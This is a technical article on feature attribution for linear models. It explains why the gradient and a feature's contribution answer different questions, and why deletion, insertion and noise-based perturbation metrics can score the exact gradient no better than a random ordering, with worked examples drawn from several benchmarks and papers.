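# The gradient as a reference explanation for linear models, and why perturbation metrics can score it no better than random

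## Linear models, feature attributions and perturbation tests

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They take a model and one input, such as a loan application, and give each feature of that input (income, existing debts, age of the oldest account) a number as a measure of its importance to the prediction. Dozens of methods exist. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that two methods applied to the same prediction often disagree sharply about which features matter more. Researchers have therefore built tests to compare methods. A common design alters the features that an explanation ranks as important and measures how much the model's output changes.

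The gradient of a linear model is the model's list of coefficients, so it is an exact attribution by construction. Some perturbation tests nevertheless give it about the same score as random numbers. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark for explanation methods, reports 0.131 for the gradient of a credit-risk model and 0.130 for random importance numbers on a test where higher is better, although the gradient's ranking of the features matches the model's coefficients perfectly.

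### What the gradient gives for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is the list of feature values, w the list of coefficients and b the constant. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default, passes the same sum through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as a probability.

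The gradient of a model at a given input is the list of its partial derivatives: for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes. Differentiating w·x + b with respect to xᵢ leaves wᵢ. The gradient attribution of a linear model is therefore w itself, at every input. Now change the input by any amounts d = (d₁, …, dₙ):

f(x + d) − f(x) = w·(x + d) + b − (w·x + b) = w·d

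The gradient is exact in the sense that it satisfies this identity for every d. Anyone who knows the coefficients can calculate without error how the output responds to any change in any combination of features, however large. For f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, raising x₁ by 2 and lowering x₂ by 3 changes the output by 8 − 6 = 2, whatever the starting point. The gradient is the only list of numbers with this property. If a list s also satisfied the identity for every d, then setting dᵢ = 1 and all the other changes to zero would give sᵢ = wᵢ.

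The gradient approximates a nonlinear function only near the input. Even so, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) proved in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that, for any differentiable classifier, the gradient is the only attribution whose prediction error shrinks faster than the change in the input as that change goes to zero.

In logistic regression, the gradient of the predicted probability is σ′(w·x + b)·w by the chain rule. Every coefficient is multiplied by the same positive factor, so the features keep their signs and order, but the overall size of the gradient depends on the input. In a diabetes model that Potyka and colleagues trained, the coefficients were 4.920 for glucose and 2.855 for body mass index. At the first test input, the corresponding gradients were 0.934 and 0.542, both about 0.19 times the coefficient. The gradient describes the effect of changing a feature exactly for the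 sum inside the sigmoid, but only locally for the probability.

All of this concerns how the output would respond to a change in the input. A feature's contribution to the current output is a different quantity, because it also depends on the feature's current value.

### Why explanations are hard to check

A neural network has no such list of coefficients to read off. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows four explanations of one positive prediction from a network that predicts diabetes. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing credit, gives body mass index a negative importance. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, gives it a positive one. The paper notes that in real settings there is no oracle to supply the correct explanation.

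Human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct, because people may mark what they expect the model to use. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. A person asked to mark the important region will outline the car, so if the classifier relies on the road, an explanation that correctly highlights the road will score badly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Evaluation by human judgement conflates the two. Potyka and colleagues add that faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, so anyone who wants to measure it must first choose a definition that can be measured.

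Artificial data with a known rule is of limited use for testing explanations, because the rule describes the data and an explanation is supposed to describe the model. Agarwal and colleagues explain how the model can differ from the rule. If the labels depend only on features A and B, but A and B correlate with C and D, a model may learn to use C and D and still predict very well. An explanation that names C and D is then correct about the model but would be marked wrong when compared with the rule.

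Linear models avoid this trap because w and b fully specify the model. Using the coefficients as ground truth is a common way around the missing oracle, according to Rawal and colleagues, who have objections to it. Potyka and colleagues ran this kind of check on logistic regression with three datasets, measuring how well each method's ranking of the features correlated with the ranking by coefficients. The gradient scored 1.000 on all three. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs at points sampled near the input, scored at least 0.976. SHAP scored only between −0.073 and 0.272, though some of the gap may arise because SHAP divides up the output rather than measuring its slope.

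*ShapBPT* (2026) uses the same approach for images. Its experiments include an artificial model whose output is the fraction of an object's pixels still visible in the picture. This function is linear, with the same coefficient for every pixel of the object and zero for every other pixel. The stated reason for using it is that a real classifier may recognise an object from partial details or weak correlations, so the object's outline is not a reliable reference for judging explanations. *ShapBPT* acknowledges that the artificial model is less realistic than a real classifier.

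A reference explanation is one that researchers treat as correct and use to check other explanations. They can also use it to check a metric. A linear model consists only of a weight vector w and a constant, so if a metric scores w no better than random numbers on such a model, something about the metric, the input or the code needs explaining.

### Replacing a feature and adding noise to it

A perturbation metric alters the features that an explanation ranks high, or those it ranks low, and measures the change in the model's output, so it needs no reference explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues give the intuition that removing the cause of a decision should force the model to change its decision.

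A model expects a value for every feature, so a tester who removes one has to put in a stand-in, called the baseline. For a table of numbers, this may be zero or the column's average. For an image, it may be black, grey or a blurred copy of the same region. Each choice has side effects. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch of image pasted on a blank canvas may lead a classifier to report a balloon. They also found that blurring is a weak way to remove small regions, since a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings, and they used constant values for their deletion test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier under several baselines, including single values, shuffled patches and images with part of their frequency spectrum removed. The ranking of the methods depended heavily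 on the baseline.

Adding noise changes a feature randomly while keeping it near its current value. OpenXAI uses this approach in two metrics. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the k features that the explanation ranks highest, holds the rest fixed, and takes the mean absolute change in the predicted probability. A good explanation should produce a large change. PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) adds the noise to the other features instead, and a small change is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeat this for every possible k and combine the results into an area under a curve.

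For a linear model, both operations are particular choices of d in the identity above. Replacing feature i by its baseline rᵢ sets dᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ, which has a fixed size and sign and can be large for one feature and zero for another. Adding noise makes dᵢ random, with a size unrelated to the feature's distance from any baseline, and taking the absolute change in the output then discards the direction of the change.

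### From a ranking to a score

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out the procedure for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by importance, and overwrote them with random values in that order, recording the classifier's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall steeply at the start. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image, and averaged the drop over the steps and over 5,040 images per dataset. Petsiuk and colleagues later introduced the best-known form of the method, the deletion metric, which replaces features with the baseline one at a time, most important first, and measures the area under the output curve. A lower area is better. Their insertion metric instead adds features to an empty or blurred input, so a higher area is better.

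With three features, the whole calculation fits in a table. The example is again f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The area is the plain sum of the outputs.

| Order of replacement | Output at the start and after each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 11 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 7, 3, 2, 0 | 12 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 7, 5, 1, 0 | 13 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 7, 6, 2, 0 | 15 |
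| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 7, 5, 4, 0 | 16 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 7, 6, 4, 0 | 17 |

The sum of 11 means little on its own, because adding 10 to the model's constant would raise every sum in the table by 40 without making any explanation worse. Researchers therefore usually compare it with the score of a random attribution, which draws importance numbers at random and so puts the features in a random order. Here the six orders average 14. An explanation that scores around 14 is no better than a random order at finding influential features, and a useful one should score lower.

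The gradient's order, in the first row, is the best available. But this input favors the gradient because every feature is exactly one unit above its baseline, so each drop in the output equals a coefficient. A different input would change the drops without changing the gradient.

Gradients have scored poorly on such tests before. Samek and colleagues tested the same neural network on two collections of photographs. Gradient-based importance maps did worse than a random ordering on one, SUN397, and better than random on the other, at least over the first steps. They suspected that the SUN397 photographs were too unlike the network's training images. They also argued that a derivative shows which change would make an image more or less car-like, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car. These causes are hard to separate in a deep network. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere,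 near its training data or far from it, so a near-random score for a linear model cannot come from a gradient that misdescribes the model.

### Where the tests are used

Perturbation tests are no longer limited to photographs. OpenXAI applies them to tables of credit applications, income records, criminal reoffending and medical measurements, in datasets of 768 to 102,209 rows. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends the image tests to models that predict a quantity instead of a class. For text, the usual measure is comprehensiveness, the drop in the output after the tester removes the top-ranked words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies this measure to six decision models and also plants known rules, so that the correct answer is known for part of the audit. The baseline problem also affected this audit, because replacing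 words with a mask placeholder made the inputs unlike ordinary text and so lowered the scores.

The scores influence which explanation method people trust. Agarwal and colleagues publish leaderboards and suggest that practitioners use them to choose a method for their application. There are few independent checks on such a choice. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of roughly 300 papers that introduced new explanation methods, of which one in three offered only anecdotal evidence and one in seven ran a user study. They also describe a more serious risk for auditors and regulators, called fairwashing, in which an explanation wrongly indicates that a protected attribute such as race played no part in a decision, when in fact it determined the outcome. An auditor can rely on a perturbation score to catch this only if the score distinguishes explanations that match the model from those that do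 not.

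## Sensitivity and contribution: two exact answers to different questions

The importance of a feature to a prediction can mean two things. One is how much the output would change if the feature changed. For a linear model this is the coefficient wᵢ, or the feature's sensitivity. The other is how much of the current output is due to the feature's current value. A value raises or lowers the output only in comparison with some other value the feature could have had, so this question needs a baseline rᵢ. The answer is the feature's contribution:

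cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the coefficients, which show that the second investment returns nearly ten times as much per dollar as the first. If this person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution even though the second ranks higher by sensitivity, and both rankings are correct.

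Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a local attribution and the contributions a global one. These labels are awkward because both attributions describe a single prediction. Ancona and colleagues also think that people who ask for an explanation usually want the contribution.

Contributions are exact in their own way. Take any set S of features and reset them all to their baselines. In the identity from the previous section this means dᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ for the features in S and zero for the rest, so the output falls by

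f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), summed over the features in S

The contributions of the features in S therefore add up to the effect of removing them together. If S contains every feature, they add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. Only contributions satisfy the equation for every S, because when S contains a single feature, that feature's score must equal the effect of removing it.

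In a nonlinear model, the effect of removing two features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and one number per feature cannot express this. Ancona and colleagues proved that the attribution methods they studied give correct sums for sets of every size if and only if the model behaves linearly. They also found nearly linear behavior in a shallow network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods gave equivalent results on this network and predicted the effect of removing nearly any number of words almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that each word affected the output independently of its context.

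### An example with four features

The following model has four features and no constant, and the baseline is 0 for every feature:

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5x₄

| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The output is 6.8, the sum of the last column. Feature 1 has the largest coefficient but the smallest contribution, because its value is only 0.1 from the baseline. Raising it by 1 would lift the output to 9.8, a bigger change than the same increase in any other feature would produce. Resetting it to 0 would lower the output only to 6.5, a smaller change than resetting any other feature would produce.

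For feature 2, sensitivity and contribution even have opposite signs. Its coefficient is negative, so raising it lowers the output. But its current value is below the baseline, so multiplying the negative coefficient by this negative difference adds 4 to the output. If the output were a credit score, we could truthfully tell the applicant that feature 2 had helped, but they would be wrong to conclude that increasing it would help further.

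The magnitude order ranks features by the absolute value of their attributions. It is 1, 2, 3, 4 for the gradient and 2, 3, 4, 1 for the contributions, so no feature has the same rank in both. The signed order ranks features by their signed attributions, from highest to lowest. It is 1, 3, 4, 2 for the gradient and 2, 3, 1, 4 for the contributions.

Multiplying a feature's coefficient by the difference between its input and baseline values gives its contribution. But if the feature equals its baseline, the coefficient can't be recovered from the contribution, which is zero whatever the coefficient. In this sense the gradient carries more information about the model. However, the usual perturbation metrics use only the order of the features, and whether the gradient's order or the contributions' order scores better depends on how the metric alters the input.

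### Why so many methods return the contribution

Several well-known attribution methods look quite different from one another and yet give the same numbers on a linear model.

Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value. For a linear model this is wᵢxᵢ, the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The formula fixes this baseline, so the user does not choose it.

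Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient along the line from the baseline r to the input x by xᵢ − rᵢ. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the average is wᵢ and the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Picard and colleagues give half this value in an appendix, apparently because they differentiate with respect to the end of the line instead of the point on it. Halving the attributions doesn't change their ranking, but they no longer add up to f(x) − f(r).

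Occlusion replaces one feature xᵢ with its baseline rᵢ and measures how far the output falls. The other terms cancel, leaving wᵢxᵢ − wᵢrᵢ.

Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, take a little more work. The features join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in output when it joins, and the Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders of joining. To calculate it, one has to decide what the model outputs when only some features are present. If absent features take their baseline values, the output with the set S present is

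v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (over j in S) + Σ wⱼrⱼ (over j not in S)

When feature i joins, only its own term changes, from wᵢrᵢ to wᵢxᵢ. Its credit is therefore wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) whichever features are already present, so its average credit is also wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). In the example, feature 2's credit is 4 whether it joins first or last.

This result depends on how absent features are treated. Sarpong and Commey describe two other treatments in wide use. One draws the absent values from a reference distribution, independently of the present values, and averages the outputs. For a linear model, the average output equals the output at the average input, so the Shapley value is still a contribution, with each feature's average as its baseline. The other treatment averages the output over the cases in the data that match the present features, and the Shapley value may then no longer equal the contribution. Suppose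 that f(x) = x₁, that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and that both average zero. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, whichever feature is added first determines the value of the other and raises the expected output from 0 to 1. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of ½, although the model ignores x₂.

Other methods also reduce to the contribution or something close to it. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the output and its baseline value back through a network layer by layer, and Ancona and colleagues proved that it agrees with gradient times input on linear models when the baseline is zero. RISE covers random parts of the input and averages the outputs over the trials that left a given feature visible. Picard and colleagues show that on a linear model this average is half the feature's contribution plus a constant shared by all features, so RISE ranks features in the same signed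 order as their contributions. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so on a linear model it returns w.

Integrated gradients can return either quantity, depending on a software setting. In Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, the setting is called multiply_by_inputs and is on by default. Turning it off removes the factor xᵢ − rᵢ and leaves the averaged gradient, which for a linear model is w. Two papers that report results for "integrated gradients" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

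Agarwal and colleagues' OpenXAI benchmark, whose implementations build on Captum and other libraries, seems to leave the factor xᵢ − rᵢ out of integrated gradients. They report that integrated gradients ranked the features exactly as the coefficients did on every dataset. With the factor included, it would have ranked features by contribution, as gradient times input does, and could not have matched the coefficients on every input. Gradient times input did much worse. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, it put only 59.9% of feature pairs in the same order as the coefficients, compared with 50.0% for random numbers.

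### Units and baselines

A coefficient depends on the unit of its feature. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a credit score for every dollar in an account. If the bank records the balance in cents instead, the coefficient has to be 0.02 to give the same predictions. The contribution stays the same because the value is 100 times larger and the coefficient is 100 times smaller.

Changing a feature's units can greatly change a gradient ranking. In the four-feature example, measuring feature 1 in units a hundredth of the size changes its coefficient from 3 to 0.03 and its value from 0.1 to 10. The model's predictions and the contributions stay the same, but the order of the features by gradient magnitude changes from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 3, 4, 1, which happens to be their order by contribution magnitude.

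Ranking features by gradient means little unless they share a scale. Pixels share one, as do the two investments in the example from Ancona and colleagues, which are both in dollars, but age in years and debt in dollars do not. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation sᵢ. The standardised feature's coefficient is wᵢsᵢ, the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, so ranking by it compares changes that are typical for each feature. This ranking also depends on the dataset, because a feature that varies more in another population will rank higher there even if the model is the same.

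Contributions have a similar weakness because they depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline for feature 2 in the example were −2 instead of 0, its contribution would drop from 4 to 0, although its coefficient would still be −2. Even zero is not always a neutral baseline, because its meaning can depend on the unit. A temperature of 20 °C with a coefficient of 1 contributes 20 relative to a baseline of 0 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 degrees, the coefficient is 5/9, and the contribution relative to 0 °F is about 37.8. The model's constant changes to keep the prediction the same. Gradient times input always uses a baseline of zero, so it gives different answers for these two versions of the same model.

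Zero can also be an informative value. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart rate of 0, which means the heart has stopped. This value should strongly affect the output of a heart disease model, yet gradient times input always gives a feature with the value 0 an attribution of 0.

### The formal case for the gradient

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* argues that the gradient is the right explanation for differentiable models with continuous features. Potyka and colleagues start from two requirements. The qualitative one is that a small increase in a feature with a positive score must raise the output and a small decrease must lower it, with the reverse holding for a negative score. They prove that the gradient meets this requirement near any input, and that any other attribution that meets it never has the opposite sign to the gradient.

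In general, an explanation's signs can be guaranteed correct only for changes near the input. Their counterexample is a classifier with one feature and the output σ(x²), which falls as x rises towards 0 and then climbs again, so no single score has the right sign for every change from x = −0.5. If each feature always pushes the output in the same direction, as in linear models and logistic regression, the gradient's signs are right over the whole range.

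The quantitative requirement is the condition on prediction error from the previous section, which only the gradient satisfies.

Contributions fail both requirements, as the four-feature example shows. Feature 2 has a contribution of +4, but raising it by 1 changes the output by −2. The proof is sound, but it only establishes which numbers describe sensitivity, not whether an explanation ought to describe sensitivity, because both requirements are about changes to the input. The gradient fails if we instead require attributions to add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. In the example, the coefficients add up to 1.5 and the difference is 6.8. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that quantitative faithfulness can be formalised in other ways, and they call it "a philosophical question" whether the gradient is what the scores should represent.

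Correct contributions need not correlate with a linear model's coefficients. In the four-feature example, the rank correlation between the two is −0.4, although both are exact. SHAP's low correlation with the coefficients in Potyka and colleagues' experiments therefore does not support their conclusion that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all. For the first patient in their diabetes test data, SHAP gave body mass index a score of −0.006 despite its large positive coefficient, which would be the right sign if the patient's body mass index was below the reference value. Some of the mismatch may be real error, since they also note that SHAP relies heavily on sampling when features are continuous. But a correlation with the coefficients cannot separate such error from the legitimate difference between contribution and sensitivity.

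One of their examples gives a practical argument for sensitivity. A credit model has learned to give low scores to an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. An explainer that fits a simpler model to the classifier's outputs may predict them well from income alone, and its explanation will then leave ethnicity out. Contributions can also hide the model's use of ethnicity. Suppose the classifier is linear, group membership is a feature with the value 0 or 1, and the baseline is 0. The contribution of that feature is then zero for every applicant outside the group, however large the coefficient. An auditor therefore needs the coefficient to check whether the model uses ethnicity, though an applicant who wants to know how many points they lost because of their ethnicity needs the contribution.

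### Benchmarks that use different references

Benchmark designers have not agreed on which of the two quantities correctly explains a linear model. OpenXAI uses the coefficients, as do Rawal and colleagues for logistic regression, so the same list is the reference for every input in a dataset.

With this reference, methods that compute contributions score badly even when they compute them correctly. One of OpenXAI's measures, rank agreement, is the share of top-ranked features that have the same position in the explanation and the reference, averaged over all list lengths. On the HELOC model, random numbers scored 0.046, while SHAP and gradient times input both scored 0.029. Gradient times input needs no sampling, and for logistic regression it ranks features exactly by wᵢxᵢ, so it did not score below random because of a calculation error.

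*XAI-Units* uses contributions as the reference. Lee and colleagues modelled the benchmark on software unit tests, which check one behaviour at a time, and they set the weights of most of its small neural networks by hand so that the correct answer is known. In the simplest network, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the reference attribution for a feature is wᵢxᵢ, the fall in the output when that feature is set to a baseline of 0. Lee and colleagues say they use a baseline because most attribution methods already have one and because it captures the full effect of a feature, whereas a gradient covers only small variations around the input.

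*XAI-Units* tested the weighted sum five times, with ten features and 1,000 inputs. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two Shapley estimators all had an average squared error of 0.000. The paper did not test the plain gradient. In the four-feature example, the differences between coefficient and contribution are 2.7, −6, −2 and 0, so the plain gradient's average squared error is about 11.8. Francesca Toni co-wrote both *XAI-Units* and *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, and the latter treats the coefficients as the ground truth.

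Captum's version of LIME with plain linear regression also had an error of 0.000 in this test, so it must have returned contributions. In the experiments by Potyka and colleagues, a different implementation of LIME produced scores that closely followed the coefficients. As with integrated gradients, you can't tell from the method's name which quantity it computes.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) also uses contributions but computes them differently. Its linear benchmark task has three classes and 20 standardised features, of which only the first five matter. Each class has its own weights, and the label is the class with the highest weighted sum after noise is added. The reference for feature j is the absolute value of Wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ), divided by the sum of these absolute values over the five features, where W holds the weights of the relevant class. Because it uses absolute values, the reference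 does not distinguish a feature that counted for the class from one that counted against it.

The weights W come from the rule that generated the labels, but the explanations are of a neural network that Katakam trained on those labels, and a network can produce the same labels in other ways. For instance, adding the same quantity to all three class scores changes none of the labels, so the labels cannot determine the weights of any one class. Katakam excludes the inputs that the network misclassified, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the network can label an input correctly without computing the same sums as the rule. The best method in this test reached a rank correlation of 0.707 with the reference, compared with 0.559 for integrated gradients and 0.521 for gradient times input. Integrated gradients with the mean as its baseline would have scored 1 on a linear model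 with these weights. The lower scores on the trained network could come from the attribution methods or from a difference between the network and the rule, and the benchmark cannot distinguish these causes.

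## Replacing inputs by a baseline: when the gradient ties with random

For a linear model, the deletion metric favors contributions over coefficients, even though it needs no reference explanation. Replacing a feature lowers the output by exactly that feature's contribution, so the score depends on how early the features with large contributions are replaced.

### Definitions

Suppose that an explanation has put the n features of an input in order. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input after the tester has replaced the first k features in that order with their baseline values. The deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each replacement, and a lower score is better:

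D = f(x⁽¹⁾) + f(x⁽²⁾) + … + f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)

Picard and colleagues use this form. The sums in the earlier three-feature table also included the output before any replacement, but that output is the same for every order, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Some papers divide by n, or join the points and measure the area under the line. Neither changes which of two orders scores better on a given input.

Insertion starts from the baseline r and restores the features' actual values in the same order. If r⁽ᵏ⁾ is the baseline with the first k features restored, the insertion score is

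I = f(r⁽¹⁾) + f(r⁽²⁾) + … + f(r⁽ⁿ⁾)

and a higher score is better. Restoring the k most important features produces the same input as deleting the n − k least important ones. An insertion curve is therefore the deletion curve for the reverse order, read backwards, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out. This is true of any model, but only if both tests use the same baseline. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive the same equivalence and add that testers typically use two different baselines, zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

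### The best order for a linear model

Resetting a set of features lowers a linear model's output by the sum of their contributions. Let c₍ₖ₎ be the contribution of the feature that the tester replaces at step k. Then

f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) = f(x) − (c₍₁₎ + c₍₂₎ + … + c₍ₖ₎)

The first feature's contribution is missing from all n outputs in the deletion score, the second feature's from n − 1 of them, and the last feature's from only one. Adding up the outputs gives

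D = n·f(x) − (n·c₍₁₎ + (n − 1)·c₍₂₎ + … + 1·c₍ₙ₎)

The best order replaces features by signed contribution, from largest to smallest. To see why, suppose the tester replaces two features one after the other. Swapping them changes only the output between the two replacements, and that output is lower if the feature with the larger contribution goes first. A swap can therefore improve any order that is not sorted this way. Features with negative contributions come last because removing them raises the output.

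The same steps for insertion give n·f(r) plus the sum in parentheses. D + I therefore equals n·(f(x) + f(r)) for any order, so on a linear model with one baseline the two metrics always give the same ranking of orders. The rankings can differ with the usual pair of baselines, black for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion. For example, a pixel in the middle of an evenly bright sky is far from black but almost equal to its blurred copy, so its contribution may be large in the deletion test and close to zero in the insertion test.

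*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* proves that sorting by contribution is also best for any increasing function of an additive model, including logistic regression. After k steps, this order has removed the k largest contributions, so the sum inside the sigmoid, and therefore the probability, is as low as k replacements can make it. In other models, the best three features to remove may not include the best two, in which case no single order is best at every step. Møller and colleagues show that if the best sets are nested, the order with the best area also gives the best set of every size. They train a neural network to find good orders for image classifiers, whereas sorting by contribution is enough for a linear model.

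The closed form also gives the average score of a random attribution. A random order is equally likely to put a feature at any step, so the average multiplier of each contribution is (n + 1)/2. The average output falls along a straight line from f(x) to f(r). *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* proposes measuring scores from this line, so that the average score of random orders is zero on additive models.

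### Scores for the four-feature example

The earlier example was f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5x₄ with the input (0.1, −2, 3, 1) and a baseline of 0. The output is 6.8 and the contributions are 0.3, 4, 3 and −0.5.

| Order | Features in order | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, signed | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Gradient, magnitude | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
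| Random, average | all 24 orders | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Gradient, signed | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 14.0 |

In the first row, removing feature 2 lowers the output by 4, to 2.8. Removing feature 3 lowers it by 3, to −0.2, and removing feature 1 lowers it by 0.3, to −0.5. Feature 4 contributes −0.5, so removing it raises the output to 0. These four outputs sum to 2.1, which matches the closed form: 4 × 6.8 − (4 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.3 − 0.5) = 27.2 − 25.1 = 2.1.

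Both gradient orders first remove feature 1, which has the largest coefficient but contributes only 0.3. The magnitude order removes feature 2 next, but the signed order leaves it until last because its coefficient is negative. Feature 2's contribution of 4 therefore stays in the output for three of the four steps, so the signed gradient scores worse than random here, although it describes the model exactly.

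### Proposition 3.1 and its proof

Picard and colleagues used the closed form to determine which attribution methods are optimal for a linear model. They state in Proposition 3.1 that with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the lowest possible deletion score, and they extend this result to insertion in a corollary. They do not list the plain gradient among these methods, but they state in a companion proposition that it is optimal when the tester adds uniform noise instead of using a baseline.

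The proposition is correct, but the proof in the appendix has a sign error. The proof replaces the deletion score with the sum in parentheses from the closed form and minimises this sum over all orders. The closed form subtracts the sum, which is the total amount removed, so the best order maximises it. In the four-feature example, the order 4, 1, 3, 2 gives the smallest sum, 8.9, and therefore the worst deletion score of all 24 orders, 27.2 − 8.9 = 18.3.

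The proof then uses the rearrangement inequality, under which a sum of products of two lists is largest when both lists are sorted in the same order. The multipliers fall from n to 1, so the sum is largest when the contributions also fall. Picard and colleagues conclude that the contributions should be in descending order, which is right for the actual problem but contradicts the minimisation they wrote down.

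They also write that only attributions of the form wᵢxᵢ satisfy the condition. This is too strong for a single input, since any attribution that ranks the features in the same order gets the same score. The gradient is also optimal when every feature lies the same distance above its baseline, as in the three-feature example.

The result for RISE rests on an idealisation: RISE sorts features by contribution if its masks keep each pixel independently. But Petsiuk and colleagues upsample coarse random masks to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels tend to appear and disappear together. A pixel then also gets credit for its neighbours' contributions, and the resulting order need not be the best one, even on a linear model. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also leaves upsampling out of its description of RISE.

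The proof works for any fixed baseline if xᵢ − rᵢ replaces xᵢ. Integrated gradients and occlusion remain optimal if they use the same baseline as the test, but gradient times input may not, because it always uses a baseline of zero. Changing one baseline value reorders the methods in the four-coefficient example. Suppose the baseline of feature 2 is −2, the feature's current value, so its contribution is 0. The best possible score is now 14.8 and the random average is 20.2. Gradient times input still ranks feature 2 first and scores 18.1. The signed gradient scores 18.0, slightly better, while ordering by the gradient's magnitude scores 20.5, slightly worse than random.

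### Why the gradient ties with random on average

Benchmarks average scores over many inputs. Suppose that the baseline of each feature is its mean μᵢ over those inputs, and that the tester always scores the same output, such as the log odds that a borrower will default. The average contribution of feature i is then

average of wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) = wᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ) = 0

If the features are replaced in the same order for every input, the average deletion curve is flat. The average output starts at f(μ), because the average output of a linear model is its output at the average input. Each replacement subtracts one feature's contribution, which averages to zero over the inputs, so the average output stays at f(μ). The average score is therefore n·f(μ) whatever the order.

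A random attribution orders the features independently of the input, so it has the same average score. The gradient of a linear model is the same at every input, so its signed order and its magnitude order are both fixed, and both tie with random. The reverse of the gradient's order also ties, and so does an order that starts with features whose coefficients are zero. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, so the features can be correlated, skewed or on different scales. The coefficients can also be very unequal.

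The four-feature example shows how the scores cancel. Suppose every feature has mean 0, and pair the input (0.1, −2, 3, 1) with its negative, (−0.1, 2, −3, −1). Negating the input reverses the sign of the output and of every contribution.

| Order | Score for the input | Score for its mirror image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, signed | 2.1 | −18.3 | −8.1 |
| Contribution, magnitude | 2.9 | −2.9 | 0 |
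| Gradient, magnitude | 8.5 | −8.5 | 0 |
| Random, average | 10.2 | −10.2 | 0 |
| Gradient, signed | 14.0 | −14.0 | 0 |

Only the signed order of the contributions beats random, because it reverses from 2, 3, 1, 4 to 4, 1, 3, 2 when the contributions change sign. Ranking the contributions by absolute value, as in the second row, also ties with random whenever inputs are distributed symmetrically around the baseline, because an input and its mirror image then get the same order. The numbers are exact, but taking absolute values discards the signs, which this test depends on.

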